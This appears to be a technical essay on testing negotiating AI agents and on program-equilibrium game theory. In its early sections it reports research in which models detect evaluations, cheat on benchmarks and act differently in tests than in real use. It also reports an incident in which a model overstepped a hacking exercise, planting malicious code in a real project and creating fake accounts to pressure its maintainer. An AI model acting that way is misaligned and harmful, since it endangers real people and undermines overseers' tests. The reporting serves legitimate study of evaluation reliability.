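A model's reply can change when the same input is run again, because of sampling and rounding, or when the input is reworded slightly. A single successful run reveals neither problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in families of four closely related prompts. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and close variants. Across all 18 models, the gap between the rates of solving a family's task at least once and solving it every time ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

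Part of the drop is arithmetic, since an agent that succeeds 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. The figures also probably understate the reliability of an agent that bargains in text. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, and visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Still, these were very strong models on elementary tasks, and someone who had tried each task once would have overestimated their reliability.

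To find out why an agent's replies vary, a tester can run some inputs several times and some in several wordings. If the replies to one exact input differ, the cause is sampling or rounding, and the tester should predict the probability of each action instead of a single action. If the replies are stable for each wording but differ between wordings, more repeats won't help, and the tester needs a wider range of inputs. For a fixed number of runs, the estimate of the overall failure rate is most precise when every run uses a different input.

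### Inputs that the test left out

The 3/n bound applies to the input distribution that the tester drew from. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in the test, Q(x) its probability in real use, and f(x) the chance that it leads to a failure. If no input is more than k times as likely in real use as in the test, then

Σ Q(x) f(x) ≤ k · Σ P(x) f(x)

so the real failure rate is at most k times the rate in the test. Suppose that 1% of the test orders were in a foreign currency, and that the buyer then expands abroad and the share rises to 20%. Now k is 20, and the bound from 10,000 clean runs goes from 3 in 10,000 to 60 in 10,000. The same weakness is visible inside the test, which contained only about 100 foreign orders and so bounds their failure rate at 3%.

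If some real inputs could never have come up in the test, no finite k exists and the test gives no bound. The test also gives no bound in practice when someone searches for an input that makes the agent fail and then uses it repeatedly.

The buyer can catch this kind of ordinary change by comparing the real orders with the test orders and by continuing to count overcharges after the test. If the true rate were 3 in 10,000, the chance of three or more overcharges in the first 1,000 real deals would be about 0.4%. A buyer who sees three should conclude that the inputs or the agent have changed.

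### When the counterpart suspects a test

Differences between an agent's behaviour in tests and in real use are a special case of the same problem. Apart from rounding and random draws, a network computes the same output from the same input whether a tester or a customer sends it. Its behaviour can differ only if test inputs contain clues that real ones lack, or the reverse. If the network is run faithfully on the exact input at decision time, the agent therefore can't distinguish that run from real use. Tests run in advance usually do contain clues, especially when the tester has to invent what the agent's tools return.

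Models can pick up clues that they are being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models with 8 to 49 billion weights and found that all of them distinguish internally between evaluation and deployment at some layers. In *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Constantin (2026) reports research that found Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when somebody is evaluating them.

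It is less clear what models do with this knowledge, and an incident at AISI shows that a model can also mistake real people for part of a test. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, but with access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it attempted a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people use. It submitted the code to a real project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated "personas".

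Järviniemi and colleagues then replayed the moment before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of information to the summary which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They did two things with each edited summary. They let the model continue the task, and separately they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. After about four edits, the model's answers more often than not described an attack as harmful and out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. With a further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. (So few runs leave a wide margin: the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.)

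This gives anyone who wants to predict a counterpart a strong reason to run the actual task and not just ask the agent what it would do. The question is a different input, and the answer can be wrong. Six of the seven models in the replays often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. But this result depends partly on the wording of the question. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

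The researchers also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how often eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI would attack outsiders. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not go through with an attack:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
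| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same score but may behave differently on other tasks. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked too difficult, so it might attack where the task is easier. Counting failures would miss this, so a tester should also read some of the clean runs.

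Test awareness makes the other rows hard to interpret. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included the claim that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate may be higher than it would be on the real internet. The newer Anthropic models' rates may be lower than they would be in real use. These models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of whether the model keeps to the limits that people intend, came up far more often in their reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement would remain in real use. The absence of such comments doesn't show that a model is unaware of a test, either. The possibility of an alignment test came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified one.

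In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six behaved worse in the tests, although one might expect the reverse. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference to its score, but telling it the test's purpose had a large effect, and the correct purpose and an incorrect one moved the score in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was also largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrong.

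peralice got a different result from Fable 5.2. One added line, which said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, cut its cheating rate in one test from 34% to 7%. The same line moved its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative. The two findings may be compatible, since the added line also hints at what the test is for. Together they suggest that a model's guess about the purpose matters more than whether it realises that it is in a test, and that results from one model may not hold for its successor.

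Anyone with the weights can easily add or remove such a line and run the test again. If the failure rate changes, it depends on clues that real use may not provide. Replaying real conversations is better still, if the tester has any. Public weights also allow a more direct method. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal values so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. Because they had trained in this habit themselves, the method may work less well on habits that nobody planted.

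Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking test failures seriously even when the agent reasons that nothing is real, because Mythos 5 reasoned the same way about real people.

### Cheaper stand-ins

Since running the counterpart's weights millions of times is expensive, a tester might train a smaller model on the counterpart's outputs and run that instead. The obstacle is showing that the two agree closely enough. If d is the share of inputs on which one of them fails and the other doesn't, then

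counterpart's failure rate ≤ stand-in's failure rate + d

Measuring d by sampling requires running both models on the same inputs. If they agree on all of 10,000 inputs, d could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. Even a billion clean runs of the stand-in alone can't lower that bound. Showing that d is below one in a million takes about 3 million runs of the counterpart, which the stand-in was meant to make unnecessary.

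Rare failures are also the hardest for a stand-in to learn. If the counterpart overcharges once in a million deals, 100,000 training examples have only about a 10% chance of including an overcharge. Even the same weights sometimes give different text when run at lower precision, and that is about as close as a copy that uses less compute can get.

A stand-in is more useful for finding overcharges than for estimating how often they happen. The tester can run it on millions of orders, pick out the few hundred that look most likely to produce an overcharge, and run the real weights on those. Any overcharge the real weights produce is real, however poor the stand-in is. If they produce none, the 3/n bound does not apply, because the tester chose those orders instead of drawing them from the input distribution.

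## Keeping two agents from simulating each other without end

A buying agent can run the seller's agent before it decides, as long as the seller's agent doesn't do the same in return. If both try, neither gets an answer. The shortest example is a program for the prisoner's dilemma that runs the other program against itself and copies the result:

```
NaiveFairBot(other):
    return other(NaiveFairBot)
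```

NaiveFairBot cooperates after one simulation against a program that always cooperates, and defects against one that always defects. But suppose both players submit NaiveFairBot, as copies A and B. To choose an action, A runs B. The simulated B must also choose an action, so it runs A, which runs B, and so on. Because of this regress, no copy ever gets an action to pass on, and neither program halts.

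Mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both be consistent with the two programs, and nothing in either program determines which one occurs, so a faster computer would not help.

The regress disappears if the players submit their programs one after the other. Oesterheld told Filan that a player who publishes NaiveFairBot first gives the second player a reason to submit a program that cooperates. Naive simulation fails when both submit at once, and Duclaux and colleagues say this is why they focus on programs that search for proofs. However, adding one line to the simulating program is enough to prevent this failure.

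### Cooperating at once with a small probability

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed the repair. The resulting program is known as the ε-grounded FairBot:

```
FairBot(other):
    with probability ε: return cooperate
    otherwise: return other(FairBot)
```

The grounding probability, ε, is a small number such as 0.05. Every copy of the program, real or simulated, makes its own random draw. Suppose each copy draws a number between 0 and 1 and cooperates at once if the number is below 0.05. One run could go like this:

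1. The real A draws 0.62, so it runs B.
2. The simulated B draws 0.31, so it runs A.
3. This simulated A draws 0.88, so it runs B again.
4. The innermost B draws 0.03, so it cooperates without running anything.

The A in step 3 copies this cooperation, the B in step 2 copies it from that A, and the real A then cooperates, after three simulations. The real B runs a separate chain with its own draws. That chain may contain any number of simulations, including none, but it also ends in cooperation, because the only line that chooses an action instead of copying one always chooses cooperation. The chance that a chain needs more than n simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ⁺¹, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so both programs halt with probability 1.

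Against a pure defector, FairBot cooperates with probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the defector once and copies its defection.

The two players do not have to submit the same text, or even use the same ε. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, notes that one player can set ε to zero, which turns that player's program back into NaiveFairBot. Both chains of simulation still end because the other player's program stops at random. He also proves that FairBot cooperates with several programs that search for proofs, including the one that Barasz et al. (2014) proposed in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. FairBot cannot establish cooperation with CliqueBot, which defects against every text except its own.

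### Why the stop has to be random

A counter would be a simpler way to end the chain, but an opponent that reads the number can exploit it. FairBot-5 could run the opponent against FairBot-4, which would run it against FairBot-3, and so on down to FairBot-0, which simply cooperates. The chain would halt after at most five simulations. But someone could submit a program that defects against FairBot-5 and cooperates with all the others. FairBot-5 would run that program against FairBot-4, see it cooperate, cooperate in the real game and get 0, while the other player got 5.

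With a random stop, every copy of FairBot has the same text. A simulated opponent therefore receives the same input as the real one, and can't use it to determine how deeply nested the simulation is. Cooper and colleagues make the same point about their own, more general programs, and compare the situation to a repeated game whose players never know whether they are in the last round.

### The link to tit for tat

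Tit for tat is a well-known strategy for playing the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against the same opponent. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Oesterheld's program does this within a single game. In the run above, the innermost B makes the opening move, and each copy outside it responds to the move before. The real A makes the fourth and last move.

The matching repeated game is one that ends with probability ε after each round, and so lasts 1/ε rounds on average. At ε = 0.05 that is 20 rounds. In the program game only the last round is real, so only its payoff counts. Round t is the last with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, which makes the expected payoff

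Σₜ ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ · uₜ

where uₜ is the payoff in round t. This is ε times the expected total over the whole repeated game. A pure defector playing tit for tat earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, or 24 over an average game. Multiplying by 0.05 gives 1.2, the defector's expected payoff against FairBot. Two cooperators would earn 60 each over the same game, which gives 3.

The same construction works for other two-player games. The programmer chooses an opening action and a rule, π, for responding to the opponent's last move. The program, called an ε-grounded πBot, takes the opening action with probability ε and otherwise simulates the opponent and applies π to the result. Oesterheld proves that such a program inherits properties of the strategy it came from, including how far an opponent can get ahead. A defector gains a 5-point lead over tit for tat in the first round and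 never adds to it. Against FairBot, the average lead is 5ε, or 0.25 at ε = 0.05.

The rule π can use only the opponent's last move. This excludes "grim trigger", which defects forever after a single defection, and "win-stay, lose-shift", which also needs the player's own last move. To see more of the past, a program would have to start several simulations, each of which could start several more, so new simulations could start faster than old ones stop. The same problem arises with three or more players, where the programs can avoid it by sharing random numbers.

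### How small ε has to be

If ε is too large, FairBot gives away so much cooperation that defecting against it pays. With the same payoffs as before (5, 3, 1 and 0), a pure defector expects

5ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε

Cooperating would earn 3, so pure defection doesn't pay as long as ε is at most 1/2.

But a player could also submit a program that defects only some of the time. However complicated that program is, all that matters here is the probability q that it cooperates when it meets FairBot. FairBot then cooperates with probability

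r = ε + (1 − ε)q

The real run and the simulated run use separate random numbers, so the two players' final actions are independent. The deviating player's expected payoff is 3qr + 5(1 − q)r + (1 − q)(1 − r), and substituting for r gives

u(q) = 1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)q − (1 − ε)q²

This curve bends downwards, so full cooperation is the best choice only if the curve is not already falling when it reaches q = 1. Its slope there is

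(3 − 5ε) − 2(1 − ε) = 1 − 3ε

so ε must be at most 1/3. At ε = 0.4, for example, a pure defector earns only 2.6, but a program that cooperates five times in six earns about 3.02. The gain is tiny, but it means that two FairBots are no longer in equilibrium, and it costs FairBot's owner more, because that player's payoff falls from 3 to 2.68.

Partial defection is tempting because it produces mismatched outcomes, which give the deviating player either 5 or 0, an average of 2.5. The matched outcomes give 3 or 1, an average of 2. In his 2022 note, Oesterheld uses a temptation payoff of 4 instead of 5, which makes both averages 2. Partial defection then loses this advantage, and the equilibrium holds for any ε up to 2/3. Anyone using FairBot in another game therefore has to redo this calculation with that game's payoffs.

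### What the simulations cost

When two FairBots with the same ε meet, each runs (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average. The number varies a lot, and a player who has to answer by a deadline should plan for the long chains:

| ε | Simulations, average | Simulations, 99th percentile | Pure defector's payoff | FairBot's payoff against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 458 | 1.04 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 89 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
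| 0.1 | 9 | 43 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 11 | 2.33 | 0.67 |

A small ε protects better against defectors but takes more computation when the other player is also a FairBot. If defectors are rare and each simulation takes a lot of computation, a value near 1/3 makes more sense than 0.01.

Filan objected that these repeated simulations seem wasteful, since a program that finds a proof of cooperation needs only the time to find the proof. Oesterheld largely agreed, but replied that the program doesn't have to run the simulations literally. A compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions, could recognise that two FairBots will only call each other until one stops. It could then draw the length of the chain directly from the right distribution and apply each copy's rule in turn. For FairBot, the compiler could skip even those steps and output "cooperate", because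 copying cooperation any number of times still gives cooperation.

This is a good answer for programs a few lines long, but a weaker one for a πBot whose rule is a neural network. Drawing the chain's length in advance still works, though the network has to run at every step.

A time limit can make an agent defect when it would otherwise cooperate. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for up to one second and defects if no answer has arrived. It can time out this way against FairBot. Suppose two FairBots with ε = 0.05 had time for only 30 simulations each and defected when they ran out. Each would defect about one time in five, but with ε = 1/3, each would defect fewer than four times in a million.

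Cooperating on a time-out would be worse, because an opponent could submit a program that stalls past the limit and then defects. A reader of the BudgetBot post suggested giving each program an allowance of computing steps, part of which it could pass on to its simulations. This would limit the total computation, but if a program can read how much of its allowance is left, it can detect whether it is being simulated, which is the same weakness the counter had.

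### Programs that always cooperate

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, which Filan called "pretty sad". FairBot earns 3 in that game, but defecting would have earned 5.

Oesterheld isn't sure that this is a mistake. If the opponent is a rock with "cooperate" written on it, defecting is free. But if somebody who understands program games submitted the program, it may be one of several that they chose between at random. For example, they could toss a coin between two programs:

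- CooperateBot, which always cooperates.
- A checker, which cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot.

Someone who defects against both gets 5 from CooperateBot and 1 from the checker, or 3 on average. Someone who cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against the checker gets 3 and 5, or 4 on average. So it pays to cooperate with CooperateBot, even though CooperateBot itself would never retaliate. (To protect the checker as well, the author would need a third program that checks behaviour towards the checker, and so on.)

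His other reply is that the problem is hard to fix. A player wants to know whether the opponent would still cooperate if the player defected. In a repeated game, the player can find out by defecting once, say in round 20, and watching the response, but a program game has only one real action. Running the opponent against some other program that defects doesn't answer the question, because the opponent can read that program's code and respond to it differently. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* runs into the same difficulty with a program that tests its opponents on CooperateBot.

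A programmer can still add special cases, such as defecting against any program that never looks at its opponent. Oesterheld thinks this is the way to win tournaments, where he guesses that about 30% of entries fundamentally don't work. But he finds it unsatisfying as a general solution. For a buying agent, the choice depends on who probably wrote the other agent. A commercial seller's agent that seems to cooperate unconditionally probably deserves more suspicion than a hobbyist's agent that does the same.

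### What a neural agent would need

A language model cannot carry out this procedure by thinking about it. The weights of another large model would not fit in its prompt, and even if they did, it could not do the billions of multiplications reliably. It can instead read a description of the counterpart and guess what the counterpart will do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving (2025)* uses language models in roughly this way, as approximate interpreters of another agent's policy. Guessing always ends, so there is no regress. But a counterpart can then benefit from looking cooperative to the guessing model, regardless of what its own weights would make it do.

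To get FairBot's guarantees, the agent needs a wrapper, an ordinary program that surrounds the network and actually runs the other model. The wrapper makes the random draw and, with probability ε, takes the opening action. Otherwise it rebuilds the counterpart's prompt, runs the counterpart's complete agent in a sandbox where it can't spend real money, and passes the result to a fixed rule or to the agent's own network. The counterpart's wrapper has to be public too, because that wrapper starts the next simulation. The sandbox must also hide how deeply the run is nested, for the same reason that a counter fails.

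At the illustrative prices used earlier, half a cent for a short exchange and 50 cents for a long task, the average chain of 19 simulations costs about 10 cents or $9.50, and a chain at the 99th percentile costs about 45 cents or $45. Waiting may be the bigger problem, because each copy needs the answer from the one inside it, so they can't run in parallel. If one exchange takes 20 seconds, the average chain takes over six minutes and the 99th-percentile chain takes about half an hour.

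Letting the network choose the response also introduces errors. Suppose that it copies the simulated action correctly 99% of the time and does the opposite 1% of the time. If η is this error rate and x is the probability that the agent ends up cooperating with another agent of the same kind, then

x = ε + (1 − ε)[(1 − η)x + η(1 − x)]

At ε = 0.05, x is only 86%, because one mistake deep in the chain changes every later action unless a second mistake reverses it. At ε = 1/3, x is 98%. A rule that sometimes forgives a simulated defection would also help, but it would cooperate more often with real defectors.

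A developer can detect this failure by recording the length of each chain and its final action. If the defections come mostly from long chains, copying errors or time limits are the likely cause. If defections are just as common after a single simulation, the counterpart probably does defect some of the time.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner avoid most of these problems by having language models submit short Python programs, so simulating an opponent only requires running its script. The simulation predicts what the script will do, and the script plays the game in place of the model that wrote it.

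### Predicting without running: reflective oracles

In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) look for a way to avoid the regress without simulating anything. They start from matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs and each predicts the other perfectly, no outcome is consistent, because the player about to lose would choose the other side.

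Their solution is an imaginary device, a reflective oracle, that programs can query about each other, even when those programs use the same oracle. Given a program M that outputs 0 or 1 and a probability p, the oracle returns 1 if M outputs 1 with probability above p, and 0 if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. This exception prevents paradoxes. For example, a program could query whether it will itself output 1 with probability above one half, then output the opposite of the answer. If the oracle returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the case where the oracle may answer at random.

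Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such oracles exist, and that agents who use one to choose the action with the highest expected payoff will play a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, they both defect. Perfect mutual prediction is therefore not enough to make agents cooperate, and FairBot does so only because its rule is to copy its opponent's predicted move.

If two NaiveFairBots used an oracle to match each other's probability of cooperating, any shared probability would be consistent, including zero, so the outcome would depend on the oracle. With grounding, their probabilities of cooperating, x and y, have to satisfy x = ε + (1 − ε)y and y = ε + (1 − ε)x, and the only solution is x = y = 1. The ε in Oesterheld's program therefore both ends the simulations and selects cooperation.

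No ordinary program can act as a reflective oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games (2025)* reports that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can keep revising its answer to each question until the answer settles, but may never be able to tell that it has settled. An agent with a deadline would have to use the current guess. The theory also assumes that all players consult the same oracle, which the paper concedes is hard to justify.

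## Simulation among three or more agents

FairBot's chain of simulations ends because each copy starts at most one more. A buying agent that faces two sellers would have reason to simulate both, and the random stop would then no longer guarantee that the simulations end.

### Why the simulations multiply

Suppose that each of three programs acts immediately with probability ε and otherwise simulates the other two. Each copy then starts an average of 2(1 − ε) simulations. If ε = 0.05, this average is 1.9, so even though some branches stop, the expected number of simulations grows to about 3.6 at the second level and 613 at the tenth.

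Let h be the probability that a copy ever halts. It halts if it acts at once or if both of its simulations halt, so

h = ε + (1 − ε)h²

The two solutions are h = 1 and h = ε/(1 − ε). Cooper and colleagues show that the smaller one applies when ε is below 1/2. At ε = 0.05, h is 1/19, or about 5%. The game has an outcome only if all three real programs halt, which happens about once in 6,900 games.

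Setting ε to 1/2 or more would make the programs halt, but each would then cooperate blindly at least half the time.

### Why one random opponent is not enough

A program could instead simulate one of the others, chosen at random. This works in a three-player prisoner's dilemma where each cooperator gives 1 to everybody and each defector keeps 2. If every program copies the move it simulated, a defection by one player spreads to the other two, and no player gains by defecting as long as ε is at most 1/3. The programs don't need to identify the first defector, because the only punishment is to defect on everyone.

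Other games need a punishment aimed at one player. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, Bob and Carol (the names are added here) each choose between cooperating, which gives 3 to all three players, and defecting, which gives 8 to the defector alone. A referee can do nothing, or can fine one of them 3 and hand the money to the other. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6. Bob's options look like this:

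| What happens | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|
| Everyone cooperates | 6 |
| Bob defects and nobody reacts | 11 |
| Bob defects and Carol defects in return | 8 |
| Bob defects and the referee fines him | 8 |
| Bob defects, Carol defects in return, the referee fines Bob | 5 |
| Bob defects, Carol defects in return, the referee fines Carol | 11 |

Only the combined response deters Bob. But suppose the referee simulates Carol and sees her defect. She may have defected first, or she may be retaliating because her own simulation showed Bob defecting. If the referee simulates each of them half the time and Carol nearly always retaliates, the fine falls on each of them half the time. Bob then averages about 8 from defecting, which is more than 6.

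Simulating Bob more often doesn't solve this. To deter him, the referee's chance of simulating him must exceed its chance of simulating Carol by at least two thirds, and to deter Carol, the reverse must hold.

### One random sequence for everybody

Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by having all programs read the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. A program hands this sequence to each of its simulations after removing some numbers from the front. In simplified form:

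```
GroundedBot(others, r):
    T = how many numbers in r come before the first one below ε
    for t = 1 to T:
        for each player j, including this one:
            action[t][j] = run j's program on r without its first T + 1 − t numbers
    return π(action)
```

Take ε = 0.05 and a sequence that begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.03. Three numbers come before the first one below 0.05, so T = 3 for every real program. The loop then does the following:

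1. At t = 1 it removes three numbers, which leaves a sequence that starts with 0.03. A program that receives this finds T = 0, skips the loop and takes its opening action. The three opening actions make up round 1.
2. At t = 2 it removes two numbers and leaves 0.88, 0.03. Each simulated program finds T = 1, works out round 1 for itself and responds to it.
3. At t = 3 it removes one number. Each simulated program finds T = 2 and responds to rounds 1 and 2.

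The last line applies the programmer's rule, π, to the three simulated rounds to choose the real action, which is in effect the move in round 4 of a repeated game. Because π receives the whole history, it can be a strategy such as grim trigger, which the two-player program could not use. The referee can now see who defected first and fine that player.

The simulations still branch, but the branches no longer make their own draws, so they all stop at the same number, 0.03. T falls by at least one with each level of nesting, so the nesting can't go deeper than T, which is finite with probability 1. Filan worried about how much the players would have to agree on. Oesterheld replied that programs with different values of ε still halt, but no longer exactly match a repeated game. They halt because they all stop by the first number below the smallest ε.

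A simulated program can't detect from the shortened sequence that it is being simulated, because the sequence looks like any other random sequence. But if the numbers come from a public feed that the program can check, it could count how many are missing.

A program may also have private random numbers, which are a problem because a simulation would not draw the same numbers as the real run. If a simulated program reads its private numbers, the full algorithm therefore replaces its action with a special mark, which π can punish. Oesterheld gives the example of a player who has to choose a password. With public numbers, everyone can predict the password, and only the threat of punishment keeps them from using it. He agreed with Filan that harmless private draws may not need punishing.

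### Which outcomes become stable

A folk theorem in game theory shows that nearly any reasonable outcome of a game can be an equilibrium under some arrangement, such as repeated play. Cooper and colleagues prove one for these programs. If players could reach a set of average payoffs by coordinating their actions, and each player gets more than the others could hold them down to, then programs of this kind with a small enough ε make those payoffs an equilibrium. Unlike Tennenholtz's theorem, this one also covers payoffs that players can reach only with a shared coin toss.

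Their test case is a game between three pirates with 30 pieces of gold:

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- A pirate who defects alone runs off with 14, and the others get nothing. If several defect, the first two in numerical order get 14 each.
- A pirate can also hire a lawyer. Two lawyers enforce a fair split whatever the third pirate does, and everyone gets 9. One lawyer can't stop a defector, and costs the client 1 if nobody defects.

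Let each program cooperate as long as every simulated round was cooperative, and otherwise hire a lawyer. Suppose pirate 1 plans to defect in some round. If the game reaches that round, it is the real one with probability ε, and she gains 4. Otherwise the real round comes later, the other two have hired lawyers by then, and she loses at least 1. Her expected gain is at most

4ε − (1 − ε)

which is zero or less when ε is at most 1/5.

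### What the simulations cost

Let N(T) be the number of program runs that one real program causes, counting itself. With n players it runs n programs for each of the T earlier steps, so

N(T) = 1 + n · [N(0) + N(1) + … + N(T − 1)]

Since N(0) = 1, this gives N(1) = 1 + n, N(2) = (1 + n)², and in general N(T) = (1 + n)ᵀ. Nearly all of these runs are repeats, though. Two runs of the same program on the same shortened sequence give the same action. There are n programs and T shortened sequences, so a program that stores its results needs only nT simulations. For three players:

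| T | Runs without storage | Runs with storage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 16 |
| 10 | about 1 million | 31 |
| 19 | about 275 billion | 58 |

The last row is the average T at ε = 0.05. Without storage, the average number of runs is even higher than you would expect from that row, because rare long sequences dominate the average. It is infinite whenever (1 − ε)(1 + n) is at least 1, which for three players means any ε up to 3/4.

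This agrees with the running times that Cooper and colleagues prove. They show that the expected time is infinite if at least two programs have an ε below 1/2. Their proof uses only that the number of calls at least doubles with each step, so their range of ε is narrower than the one from the exact count. With storage, they also find at most nT distinct calls, and the expected time is finite and polynomial in 1/ε, provided π itself runs in polynomial time.

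At the illustrative prices used earlier, 57 simulations cost about 29 cents for short exchanges and $28.50 for long tasks. The wait can be no longer than with two players, because the programs within a round can run in parallel. But the sandbox has to answer a simulated program's own requests from the stored results, because letting each simulation start over would bring the total back to 275 billion runs.

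### When the players share no random numbers

Players without a public source of random numbers may be able to make one. Each player puts a random string of bits in their program, and the programs combine the strings so that each bit of the result is 1 when an odd number of the players' bits in that position are 1. If the others choose their bits at random, no player can influence the result, as long as nobody sees the others' strings before choosing their own. A finite string can produce only finitely many sequences, though, so there is a largest possible T. A program that recognised it could rule out being in a simulation and safely defect. Cooper and colleagues hope that, with long strings, working out the largest T would take too much computation.

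If there is no shared sequence, each program can run the same algorithm on private numbers and pass those to its simulations. The programs still halt and need the same amount of computation, but each player simulates a different repeated game. Oesterheld described to Filan how one player might simulate a history in which Alice defects and everyone joins in punishing her, while another simulates a history in which everyone cooperates. In the real game, the first player is then the only one to punish Alice, which happened in neither simulation.

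Pirate 1 can exploit this. Her program looks at the number right after the first one below ε, and defects if it is under 3/4. No simulation removes that number, so within one player's simulations she defects in either every round or none, and looking at more rounds doesn't help catch her. Pirates 2 and 3 each detect her with a probability of at most 3/4, independently of each other and of what she really does.

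If they respond with lawyers, both hire one with probability 9/16, and she gets 9. In the other 7/16 of cases the lawyers can't stop her, and she averages 13 (14 three times in four, otherwise 10), so her overall average is 10.75. If they respond by defecting, she gets 14 in the three games in four where she defects, 10 in the one game in 64 where nobody does, and 0 in the rest, for an average of about 10.66. Mixing the two responses is no better. In every case she earns more than the 10 she would get by cooperating.

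Cooper and colleagues generalise this into a test for which equilibria survive. Let vᵢ be player i's payoff in the proposed outcome, s the planned strategies, s′ᵢ a deviation and pⱼ player j's punishment for it. The others need punishments such that, for every deviation and every probability q,

vᵢ ≥ uᵢ((1 − q)sᵢ + q·s′ᵢ, with each other player j at (1 − q)sⱼ + q·pⱼ)

Player i must not gain when every player switches independently with the same probability. Any equilibrium of these programs must meet this condition, and a slightly stricter version guarantees an equilibrium.

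Even with two players, the programs can't sustain some outcomes. Suppose that player 1 has $3 and can either keep it or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 can then keep all $6 or return $4. If player 2 keeps everything with a small probability, player 1 rarely punishes it at the right time by keeping the $3. Player 2 gains an extra $4 whenever its greed goes unpunished, while a punishment when it would have returned the $4 costs it only $2. So the programs can't sustain an outcome in which player 1 sends the money and player 2 returns $4.

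A different pair of programs can. Player 2 submits a program that always returns the $4, and player 1 submits one that simulates it twice with independent random numbers and sends the money only if it was fair both times. If player 2 switches to being greedy with probability q, the expected payoff is

(1 − q)² · (2 + 4q)

which is 2 at q = 0 and falls from there. With a single simulation it would be (1 − q)(2 + 4q), which rises to 2.25 at q = 1/4, so the second simulation is necessary. Player 1 can afford repeated simulations because player 2's program doesn't simulate anybody.

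The full folk theorem returns, for outcomes that need no shared coin toss, when payoffs are additively separable. This means that each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action. It then makes no difference whether two punishments happen together, because only their probabilities count. The game with the referee is of this kind. If Bob defects with probability q, he gains 5q, and Carol and the referee each detect him with probability at least q(1 − ε) and take 3 from him. His net gain is at most

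5q − 6q(1 − ε)

so he is deterred when ε is below 1/6. Before relying on private random numbers, a programmer should therefore check whether the punishments work separately, like the fines, or only together, like the two lawyers.

### Why no simulating program can do better in general

Cooper and colleagues prove that no cleverer program can save the pirates if it learns about the other programs only by running them, with no shared randomness, and if no program punishes the others by refusing to halt.

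Their argument looks at how deeply a program's simulations are nested in a given run. A program whose simulations go t levels deep can detect only deviations that occur in runs with fewer than t levels. Suppose pirate 1 defects in her deepest runs, choosing the greatest depth t that she still reaches at least 3/4 of the time. Defecting in return can't deter her, because she would get 14 at least 3/4 of the time, or 10.5 on average. The other two need lawyers, and both have to hire one. Let a be the probability that she defects and b the probability that pirate 2 detects it. Even if pirate 3 always detects it, deterring her requires

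4a(1 − b) − b ≤ 0

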